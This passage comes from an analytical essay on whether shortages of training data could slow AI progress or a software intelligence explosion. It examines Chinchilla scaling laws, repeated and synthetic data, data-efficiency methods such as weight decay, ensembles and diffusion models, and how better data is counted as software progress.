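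If the stock of data is fixed, doubling research effort raises capacity by only 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 doublings, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If AI also produces data, and doubling the effort spent on that yields half a doubling of data, the total is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.1, and progress accelerates. Data production can therefore cause acceleration without being explosive on its own, but only if it is automated. The 5% in the economists' simulation is an average assumed for other sectors and might be much too high or too low for data production.

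| Model | Main inputs | Main output | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | Compute requirement, gap, spending, returns to research | Time from 20% to full automation | Omitted; acknowledged as a limitation |
| *GATE* | Compute requirement, returns to research, costs of expansion | Growth, investment and automation | Omitted; acknowledged as a limitation |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Human-only research times, AI speed-up | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | No separate term; any waiting time shrinks with the rest |
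| AI Futures Model | Compute, labour, research taste, capability trends | Dates from automated coding to superintelligence | Proportional to algorithmic progress; past growth is part of the trends |
| Davidson and colleagues | Links between sectors, diminishing returns, automation by sector | Condition for explosive growth | Not mentioned in the abstract; could be a sector |

### Compute as a currency

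When a commenter complained that Davidson's model ignores training data, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, agreed that it ignores possible data bottlenecks. But he argued that compute is important enough to serve as the unit for measuring the other inputs, and that this is basically what Cotra and Davidson do. If data did turn out to be the bottleneck, he thought timelines would be longer. He was less sure how it would affect takeoff, because that depends on how the problem is eventually solved, and takeoff could be faster in some scenarios.

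Kokotajlo didn't expect a lack of training data to cause much delay. He argued that smart people generate their own, as mathematicians do when they prove things and learn from one another's proofs, and that AI systems at about the human level should be able to do the same. He also thought algorithms might become more data-efficient, as the human brain seems to be.

Measuring data in compute makes sense when compute can produce the data at a roughly known rate. Davidson does something like this with Cotra's horizon lengths, converting the need for longer experience into additional training FLOP. If samples lasting seconds are enough to automate 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks need samples lasting months, he widens the gap in training compute between them to more than five orders of magnitude.

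In his best-guess scenario, there would be enough compute to generate the data, at least in quantity. By the time anyone trains AI that can do all cognitive tasks, there is enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it. If one in a hundred of them wrote ten tokens a second, they would take 100 minutes to produce 6 quadrillion tokens, the amount that Cotra's short-horizon median would require under the Chinchilla rule. But those tokens might not be worth training on, and the copies exist only after somebody has trained the system. Kokotajlo's argument from mathematics also concerns AI at about the human level. It is a better reason to expect progress to continue after that point than to dismiss a data shortage before it, when a shortage would most affect how soon such AI arrives.

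A rate of exchange may also hold only over a limited range. In Davidson's framework, for example, letting a trained model think for longer can substitute for training compute, but only up to a point. He cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He guesses that this substitution could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and the reviewer's analysis put the limit at about three. A modeller could treat data the same way by estimating how much compute makes up for a given data shortage and setting a cap beyond which more compute no longer helps, where data would need a separate term.

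Some kinds of data have no rate at which compute can replace them. A simulation can show how the machines in a particular factory fail, or how patients respond to a new drug, only if it is already accurate enough, and making it accurate usually requires the missing measurements. A forecaster can still allow for this by raising the compute requirement, but cheaper chips and better software then shorten the delay in the forecast, even though they will not shorten a year-long clinical trial.

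## How far compute can replace data within a training run

For language models, a modeller doesn't have to guess the rate of exchange between compute and data. One estimate comes from the Chinchilla team's equation, which Epoch AI used in its Direct Approach:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, each used once. E is the error that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the part due to the model being too small, and B/D^β is the part due to training on too little text.

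### The floor on loss

The Chinchilla team's published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the equation again. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The corrected equation is:

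L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It agrees with the team's own ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published constants imply about 70.

If D is fixed and N grows without limit, the parameter term shrinks to zero and the loss approaches a floor of E + B/D^β. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which uses about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

- parameter term: 482.01 / (10¹²)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0323
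- data term: 2085.43 / (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0316
- reducible loss: about 0.0639

Suppose the developer wants to halve the reducible loss, to 0.0319. If more text is available, this means halving both terms, which takes 7.3 times the parameters (2^(1/0.3478)) and 6.7 times the tokens (2^(1/0.3658)). The new run has 7.3 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, and uses about 49 times the compute.

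With only the original 15 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.0316. Halving the sum of the two terms then requires the parameter term to fall from 0.0323 to less than 0.0004, which takes about 380,000 times the parameters and compute. Even with unlimited parameters, the sum would fall only slightly below half its original value.

The result would be much the same for a starting model of a different size. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, α times the parameter term of the loss equals β times the data term. Because α and β are close, the two terms are nearly equal. Adding unlimited parameters without more data would remove only the parameter term, which is β/(α + β), or 51%, of the reducible loss. A developer could therefore halve the reducible loss once by adding parameters, but halving it again would require more data.

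Smaller shortages take much less compute to overcome. The developer in the earlier example wanted to train 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens but could find only 5 trillion, a quarter of the intended data. According to the formula, a model with 12 trillion parameters would reach the same loss on those 5 trillion tokens with about three times the training compute, though it would also take about twelve times as much compute to run. With 2.5 trillion tokens (an eighth of the intended data) or fewer, no number of parameters would be enough.

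Developers may also have more to gain from a bigger model before they approach the floor. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that they usually train smaller models on more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. This makes the parameter term larger than the data term.

These figures are extrapolations. The original runs had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and the example has about 60 times as many parameters and 30 times as many tokens. The standard error of E is 0.03, about half of the example's reducible loss. With the Chinchilla team's unrounded constants, the data term would be 0.072, and unlimited parameters would remove only a third of the reducible loss.

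### Parameters and data as complements

The elasticity of substitution shows how quickly parameters lose their value as a replacement for data. The number of tokens that one extra parameter can replace, at constant loss, is:

(αA/N^(α+1)) ÷ (βB/D^(β+1))

With both exponents near 0.36, the number of tokens that one more parameter can replace is proportional to (D/N)^1.36, so it falls by about 1.36% when the number of tokens per parameter falls by 1%. The elasticity of substitution is therefore 1/1.36, or about 0.74. The exact exponents give the same figure when the compute budget is divided optimally, where the elasticity is 2/(2 + α + β). Because the elasticity is below 1, parameters and data are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly limits the result.

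This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any formula that adds two terms of this kind gives an elasticity of substitution below 1. The Chinchilla team's choice of equation therefore guaranteed that parameters and data would be complements, and their experimental results determined only how strongly.

Experiments with limited data suggest that parameters are a worse substitute for data than the Chinchilla formula implies. The formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, so training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the increase was greater for larger models. A developer who is short of data therefore gains less from a larger model than the formula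 predicts. *Skaling* (2026) also links the two terms. When both formulas were fitted to a restricted selection from one set of training runs, its errors in the most distant extrapolation were about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. When both were fitted to all the runs, the errors were about the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the Chinchilla advice to be robust, and neither result overturns it for developers with plenty of text.

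### Using the same text again

The simplest way around the floor is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and co-authors extended the Chinchilla formula to cover this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the central equation. If a developer has U different tokens and makes R extra passes over them, the training is worth as much as a single pass over this many fresh tokens:

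U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 estimate for ordinary language models as about 15. With that value, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and unlimited passes are worth one pass over 16 times as much.

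If this held for the trillion-parameter model, about eight passes over its 15 trillion tokens would train it as well as 100 trillion fresh ones. Halving the reducible loss would take about 60 times the compute, compared with 49 times for fresh text, so a modeller could almost ignore the data shortage. The 60-times estimate leaves out a second part of the 2023 equation, which discounts parameters beyond what the dataset can support and would raise the compute needed.

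Newer work suggests that the 2023 equation overstates the value of repeating data, because it assumes an extra pass never raises the loss. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over datasets of 50 million to 6 billion tokens. After enough passes the loss rose because the models were memorising the text, and this took fewer passes when the model was larger relative to its dataset. Their version of the equation adds a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens.

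The penalty changes how a developer should use compute. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 equation favours training a 950-million-parameter model for seven passes over the data, while the new one favours training a 2.2-billion-parameter model for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error (17.7 versus 19.3).

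Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, come closest to measuring a general exchange rate between compute and data. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, then worked out what fraction of a fresh token each repeated or paraphrased token was worth. As in the 2023 equation, the total benefit of repetition levelled off, but here the maximum benefit fell as models and datasets grew. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their fit implies that unlimited repetition adds the equivalent of about four more datasets of the same size.

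For the trillion-parameter example, the same fit implies that repetition would add the equivalent of only about a fifth of the dataset, stretching 15 trillion tokens to about 18 trillion. Halving the reducible loss would then take a few thousand times the compute. The estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates across a factor of more than 1,600 in model size, but the trend is a reason not to apply the results of small experiments unchanged to the largest runs. By Qin and colleagues' own extrapolation, the common rule that four passes over the data are safe fits models of about 3 billion parameters, and larger models should be trained with fewer.

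### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Repeating data fails because models memorise it. Several methods use extra compute to prevent memorisation or to help the model learn more from each pass. Researchers usually report the gain as a data-efficiency multiple, which is how many times as much data a baseline method would need to reach the same loss.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied training on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. The baseline already repeated the text and used the best model size found. Its lowest loss was 3.75, and more passes or parameters raised the loss.

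They first increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero during training to discourage memorisation. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models always did better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43, which gives a multiple of 2.29.

Next they trained ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same text from different random starting points, and averaged the predictions within each group. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, and an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size gave an estimated loss of 3.17 and a multiple of 5.17. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiple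 of 3.75.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member processes every token. Distillation reduces this compute by training one small model, the student, on a mix of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. A 300-million-parameter student kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble eight times its size.

The method also requires a lot of training compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the paper's tuning rule suggests, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is more than 10,000 times the compute the Chinchilla rule prescribes for 200 million tokens.

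*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) builds a large ensemble with less compute. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and saves a copy at the end of every cycle. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before. The method then weights the copies by how much they help on text kept out of training. With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, it reached a multiple of about 12 after 256 passes and 12.9 after 960, so almost four times the compute added little. The baseline was less demanding than that of Kim and colleagues, and a conventional ensemble of eight models already had a multiple of about 10 by this measure.

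Another approach changes what the model predicts. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one, so its task changes with each pass over the data. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated an R\* of about 500 for such models on datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens. In the largest of these tests, Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes (*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, 2025). It overtook a next-token model trained under the same conditions.

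Much of this advantage may come from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary models. At 257 million parameters, Xu and colleagues found a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for an ordinary model with the usual weight decay. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, at 3.42 against 3.48. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, and finds that regularised ordinary models can match it. Ni and colleagues disagree, since adding noise in their tests helped ordinary models but did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues also hid random tokens from ordinary models that already had strong weight decay, and the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

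Developers can also use compute to write new text from old. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, and the best one had a data-efficiency multiple of 1.8 with help from an outside model.

### Whether the gains last at larger scales

Changes to a model's architecture can also save tokens, and researchers have tested some at much larger scales. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a modified 8-billion-parameter model needed about 30% fewer tokens than the standard version to reach the same score on a test of knowledge. This is a multiple of about 1.4 on a run of 1 trillion tokens, though data was not scarce in the experiment.

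| Method | Data-efficiency multiple | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.09 measured, 2.29 in the limit | 200 million tokens, up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 measured, 5.17 in the limit | 200 million tokens, five models of 1.4 billion parameters |
| Many saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9, against a weaker baseline | 100 million tokens, 1.8 billion parameters |
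| Hidden input tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3, on top of strong weight decay | 200 to 400 million tokens, up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Changed architecture (*Physics of Language Models*) | About 1.4 | 1 trillion tokens, 8 billion parameters |

The large multiples come from very small datasets. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar curves, which would mean the multiple stays constant as data grows. But they expect these fits to be noisy, and 15 trillion tokens is more than 9,000 times their largest dataset. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the multiple does not stay constant, but they tested repetition and paraphrasing rather than ensembles. This evidence is compatible with a multiple anywhere from about 1.2 to more than 5 for the largest training runs.

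Even a large multiple lowers the floor by a limited amount. Halving the data term takes 6.7 times the data, so a multiple of 5.17 cuts the term by a little less than half, and a multiple of 12.9 cuts it by about 60%. To lower the floor further, a developer needs new data or a better method.

Specialised data may offer more room for improvement. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from better training settings, which the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

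These experiments mostly measure performance on new text similar to the training data, or on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They show how a model can learn more from data a developer already has, but not how to fill gaps in that data.

### A warning from compute and labour

Economists have asked a similar question about whether more researchers can make up for a lack of compute for experiments in AI research. If they can, the condition for a software intelligence explosion is r > 1, as derived earlier. If compute and labour are complements, millions of automated researchers would end up waiting for experiments. Progress would then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

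One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the labs responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of close-to-full-size experiments it could run, which may be what matters. Each of these experiments needs more compute as the largest models grow, so experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

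The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. The labs' research compute is not public, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, since calculating the price of compute another way lowers it to 0.89.

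Their model has no data input, and none of the other studies discussed here uses labs' spending to estimate how well compute or labour replaces data. Qin and colleagues' exchange rate is the nearest equivalent, but it covers repeated and paraphrased text within a single training run, not what a lab could achieve by hiring experts or building new tasks. Estimating that would require knowing how much data each lab acquired and what it paid.

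An estimate for data could also depend on whether economists count the tokens a lab has or divide that count by the number its largest model needs. If a lab doubled its data while the amount its largest model needed grew fourfold, its data would double by the first measure but halve by the second.

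## Making training data with compute

A developer who has run out of text can have a model write more. A generator model produces the text, a filter or verifier rejects some of it, and the developer adds the rest to the training set. How far this stretches the data depends on what the new text is worth:

effective tokens = human tokens + q × generated tokens

Here q is the value of a generated token relative to a human one. When q is 1, generated text is as useful as fresh human text, and when q is 0, it is useless. Qin and colleagues used an equation of this form to value repeated and paraphrased text.

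### The cost of a larger, weaker dataset

In the running example, a developer with 15 trillion tokens wants to halve the reducible loss of a trillion-parameter model. That requires 7.3 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, so generated text has to supply the missing 85 trillion effective tokens. Assuming q is 0.25, the developer has to generate 340 trillion tokens.

Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter the generator uses for that token. With a generator of 100 billion active parameters, the costs are:

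- generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- training: 6 × 7.3 × 10¹² × 3.55 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Generating the data takes less than 0.5% as much compute as training. Most of the extra compute goes to training, because the new model has to process 355 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion. Training therefore takes about 3.6 times as much compute as it would with fresh text, or about 170 times as much as the original run. With fresh text it would take 49 times as much as the original run, and a bigger model trained once on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 380,000 times as much.

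| q | Generated tokens needed | Generation compute (FLOP) | Training compute (FLOP) | Training compute relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 170 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 340 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 850 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁸ | 8.7 |

Filtering increases the compute needed to generate each token the developer keeps. Using a filter model as large as the generator to read every token roughly doubles that compute, and rejecting nine tokens in ten multiplies it by ten. Even so, at a q of 0.25, the generator could write about 230 tokens for every one kept before generation used as much compute as training.

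Generation takes a larger share of compute when the generator is about as big as the model being trained. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) used a generator of about 1 billion parameters. Training and running it took 27% of total GPU time for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its projections for 2030 because the evidence was mixed, but it did estimate how much compute generating the data would take. It assumed that the generator was trained with a tenth of the new model's training compute and reasoned step by step, using ten times the usual compute per token. Based on earlier work, it also assumed that this extra reasoning would raise the quality of the output to the new model's level, a q of about 1. Generating the data would then take about as much compute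 as training on it, so the total would roughly double.

By that calculation, the developer in the example would use about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total with the better data, roughly half as much as with the weaker data. But Epoch AI called the idea very speculative, and noted that the benefit of extra reasoning usually levels off after 10 to 100 times the normal compute. The developer's existing model also used only 1/49 as much compute as the planned one would, so closing the gap would take at least two rounds of generating data and training.

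### Measured values of q

Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters with a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Their system, SynPro, uses a generator to rephrase each document or turn it into another form, such as questions and answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering material the model has not yet learned. When the model stops improving, the system updates the generator and produces a new batch of text.

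Effective tokens are the amount of fresh text that would give the same average score on nine tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The 400-million-parameter model had 0.8 billion human tokens and processed 48 billion tokens, including repeats. It performed as if it had seen 34 billion fresh tokens, so q, the value of each token beyond the first pass, was about 0.7 of a fresh token. The same calculation gives a q of about 1 for the two larger models. An earlier rephrasing system had q values of about 0.35 and 0.45 at the two sizes tested.

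A q of 1 estimated this way is uncertain because tiny differences in score become large differences in effective tokens. Going from 48 to 61 billion fresh tokens raised the smallest model's average score by only 0.12 percentage points. The comparison also depends on the test. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro beat fresh text by about five points on a test of common-sense questions but lost by more than three on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the best continuation of a passage.

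Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found that q depends on what the developer mixes the generated text with. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary ones, which suggests a q of at most about 1. But at larger data budgets, models trained on a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as models trained only on ordinary text.

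If q were fixed, each rephrased token would have to be worth 13 to 28 ordinary ones to produce those savings, and the rephrased-only result rules that out. The two kinds of text must therefore complement each other, perhaps because the rephrased text is cleaner and the ordinary text more varied. Kang and colleagues found that the generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary and that no single source covered all the words common in their test sets.

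The measured value of synthetic data also depends on the text it is compared with. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, which are easy to improve on. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that training on its synthetic data was up to 7.7 times as fast as on open web data, but only 2.7 times as fast as on Nemotron-Synth, another synthetic dataset. A modeller who takes q from such a study should check that the study's human text is as good as the text the developer already has.

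A bigger generator doesn't reliably raise q. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter generator produced better data than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one did no better and was sometimes worse. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens to compare methods in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and found no further benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters. Rephrasing therefore needs little compute, but these results also count against assuming that a developer can always raise q by using more compute for generation.

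### Whether q falls as the synthetic share rises

q falls quickly as simple paraphrases are added. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write up to 16 versions of each document, in styles such as tables and lists of questions. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 20 human-written tokens per parameter, their fit gives an average q of about 0.5 with one paraphrased token per human token, and about 0.2 with four. Under the same fit, unlimited paraphrasing would add the equivalent of only 0.7 times the original dataset.

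In the running example, generated text has to add the equivalent of 5.7 original datasets. If a ceiling of this kind is lower than that, the developer can't reach 100 trillion effective tokens with any amount of generated text. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

SynPro did better than this fit predicts. By the fit, paraphrasing can add at most about five datasets' worth of text for a 2-billion-parameter model with 4 billion human tokens, but Yu and Xiong's model gained the equivalent of about 17. The fit is extrapolated to that size and predicts loss rather than test scores, but the result still suggests that the limit depends on the method. Without reinforcement learning, SynPro's effective tokens at 400 million parameters fell from 34 billion to 14 billion.

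Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text in the training data settled at around 30%, and that a high share hurt larger models more. Generated textbooks did worse, with a best share below 5% in small runs. Some of the harm may come from model collapse, a loss of variety when models train on model output, though Kang and colleagues saw signs of it only with the textbooks.

In the running example, 96% of the tokens are generated, far above Kang and colleagues' 30%. But they had plenty of web text, so each generated token replaced a fresh human one. Once human text has run out, a generated token replaces a repeated one, which is easier to improve on. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes runs of about a trillion tokens that combined repeated real text with generated text. The best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter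 one. The larger model wasn't tested with shares above 25%, so its optimum may be higher.

Gains from adding synthetic data also shrink in mathematics, a narrow subject where answers are easy to mark. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) had models combine concepts from different web documents into new mathematics problems and then solve them. They continued training existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of these solutions, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71% on a mathematics test. Their fitted curve predicts 81.6% with 300 billion tokens but only 83.2% with 4 trillion.

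The predictions extend up to almost 900 times beyond the data. They imply that the 3-billion-parameter model overtakes the 8-billion-parameter one by 1 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. The slowdown is plausible, but where it happens is very uncertain.

On balance, q falls as a developer adds more generated text from the same sources, though better methods can slow the decline. The effect of model size is less clear. The fitted curves mostly predict a lower q for larger models, but direct tests at 2 and 6 billion parameters showed no such drop. Hugging Face, the company behind Niklaus and colleagues' study, lists Nemotron 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 among recent models that rely on synthetic data. This shows that synthetic data is worth including in a mixture, but not that it could replace most human text in the largest runs. A constant q is therefore safest for a modest expansion, while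 a forecast that assumes many times the human supply should use a declining q.

### Where the added information comes from

Rewriting mostly makes existing information easier to learn. A model may miss a fact buried in a badly written web page but learn it from a clear question and answer. The model doing the rewriting can also add information from its own training that the source document lacks. According to Transformer, large companies routinely use their biggest models to train smaller ones in this way. This helps a company that is behind, but a leading developer has no better model to learn from.

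Yu and Xiong tested whether SynPro depended on such outside knowledge. They built a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, and the data it produced was worth 32 billion effective tokens, nearly as many as before. So most of the gain did not come from a better-informed generator. The process still used outside information, because other models judged quality and faithfulness, and a separate collection of tasks helped determine what the generated data should teach.

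When a computer can check a model's answers, the check adds information. Suppose a model makes a thousand attempts at a hard problem and a program identifies the only correct one. Picking that attempt out of a thousand supplies about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000) that the model didn't have, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions. In mathematics and programming, the answer follows from the rules, so computation can reveal it even if nobody has written it down. Epoch AI's most extreme precedent for making data with compute is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate its games as to train the network.

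A verifier's accuracy matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 10% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are. More attempts would produce more accepted answers, but the proportion of correct ones would stay the same. A perfect verifier would accept only correct answers in both cases, but the generator would need about 10 attempts per accepted answer in the first case and 100 in the second.

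Epoch AI suggests that checking work may be easier than producing it in other fields too, since reviewing a research paper is usually easier than writing one, and that AI models could do the reviewing. This could work when the reviewer notices mistakes that the generator makes, but if the two share a false belief, the reviewer will keep approving it. Chan and colleagues say the key question for data is how widely learning from checked attempts will generalise.

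Checking can't supply missing facts about the world, such as how patients respond to a new drug. Transformer describes sceptics who argue that models can't generate realistic data about messy settings until they have trained on some. This objection is weaker when the facts are available and the model only has to work out what follows from them.

### How much compute laboratories spend on data

AI companies don't usually publish the share of their compute that goes to generating data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, they estimate 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax in roughly the year to mid-2025. The remaining spending is an upper limit on what went to synthetic data, because it also covers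 experiments, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu could not divide it further.

Transformer reports that some people guess data generation uses around 20% of compute. If that means research compute, data generation would have accounted for about $1 billion of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on it in 2024, or twice the cost of its final training runs. Transformer doesn't name a source for the figure, and it isn't clear whether it includes the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning.

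A share that large would be hard to explain by bulk rephrasing, which used less than half a percent as much compute as training in the running example. For generation to use twice as much compute as training in that example, the generator would have to write about 460 tokens for every token kept. Long chains of reasoning and repeated attempts at hard problems can use that many. Part of the gap may also come from measuring spending instead of FLOP, because chips generating text usually run further below their peak speed than chips in a training run.

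## Better data counted as software progress

A developer that filters its web pages more carefully can reach the same test score with less training compute. Forecasters count this saving as software progress because their usual method compares models' capabilities with their training compute and credits better software with any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

Counting better data as software progress hardly matters for a forecast of the next year or two, but it matters a great deal for the argument about a software intelligence explosion. That argument uses the rate at which human researchers have improved software to predict what would happen if AI did the research. If part of the improvement came from data that extra researchers could not have produced, the historical rate overstates what automated researchers could achieve.

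### Measuring software progress

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two methods of measuring software progress. One picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it, and measures how fast the compute they needed fell over time. The other fits a statistical model of compute, capability and release date to a large set of AI systems. Both treat software as a residual. If one model took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and another took 10²³ a year later, software progress that year would count as tenfold, whether the second developer invented a better architecture or paid mathematicians to write out solutions.

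Forethought's first paper on the intelligence explosion, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, counts better data as software progress but groups more data of the same kind with compute. That fits the training formula, which includes the number of tokens but not their quality.

The estimates are very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that fivefold reduction would be 5¹², or about 244 million times a year. More sensible estimates cluster between 3 and 20 times a year, but they have problems too. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and he concedes that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. His best guess, covering all stages of training, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold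 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.

A tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to explain by researchers' known inventions alone. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in architecture add up to that much. He thinks better data accounts for most of the gain, and that some improvements also save more compute in larger training runs.

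### The case that most of it is data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should track data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms. His main example is the open model Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2, an older open model with almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge credits Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data and had revenues of around $1 billion each, mostly, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories.

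He accepts that some algorithmic advances are real, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though that also depends on having the problems. He admits that his evidence is thin, calling it "just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison can't separate the effect of better text from that of more text, or general ability from preparation for the tests.

Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is a more than thirtyfold gain. Both writers also cite Phi, Microsoft's series of small models trained largely on synthetic text, as a sign of how much a model of fixed size can gain from better data.

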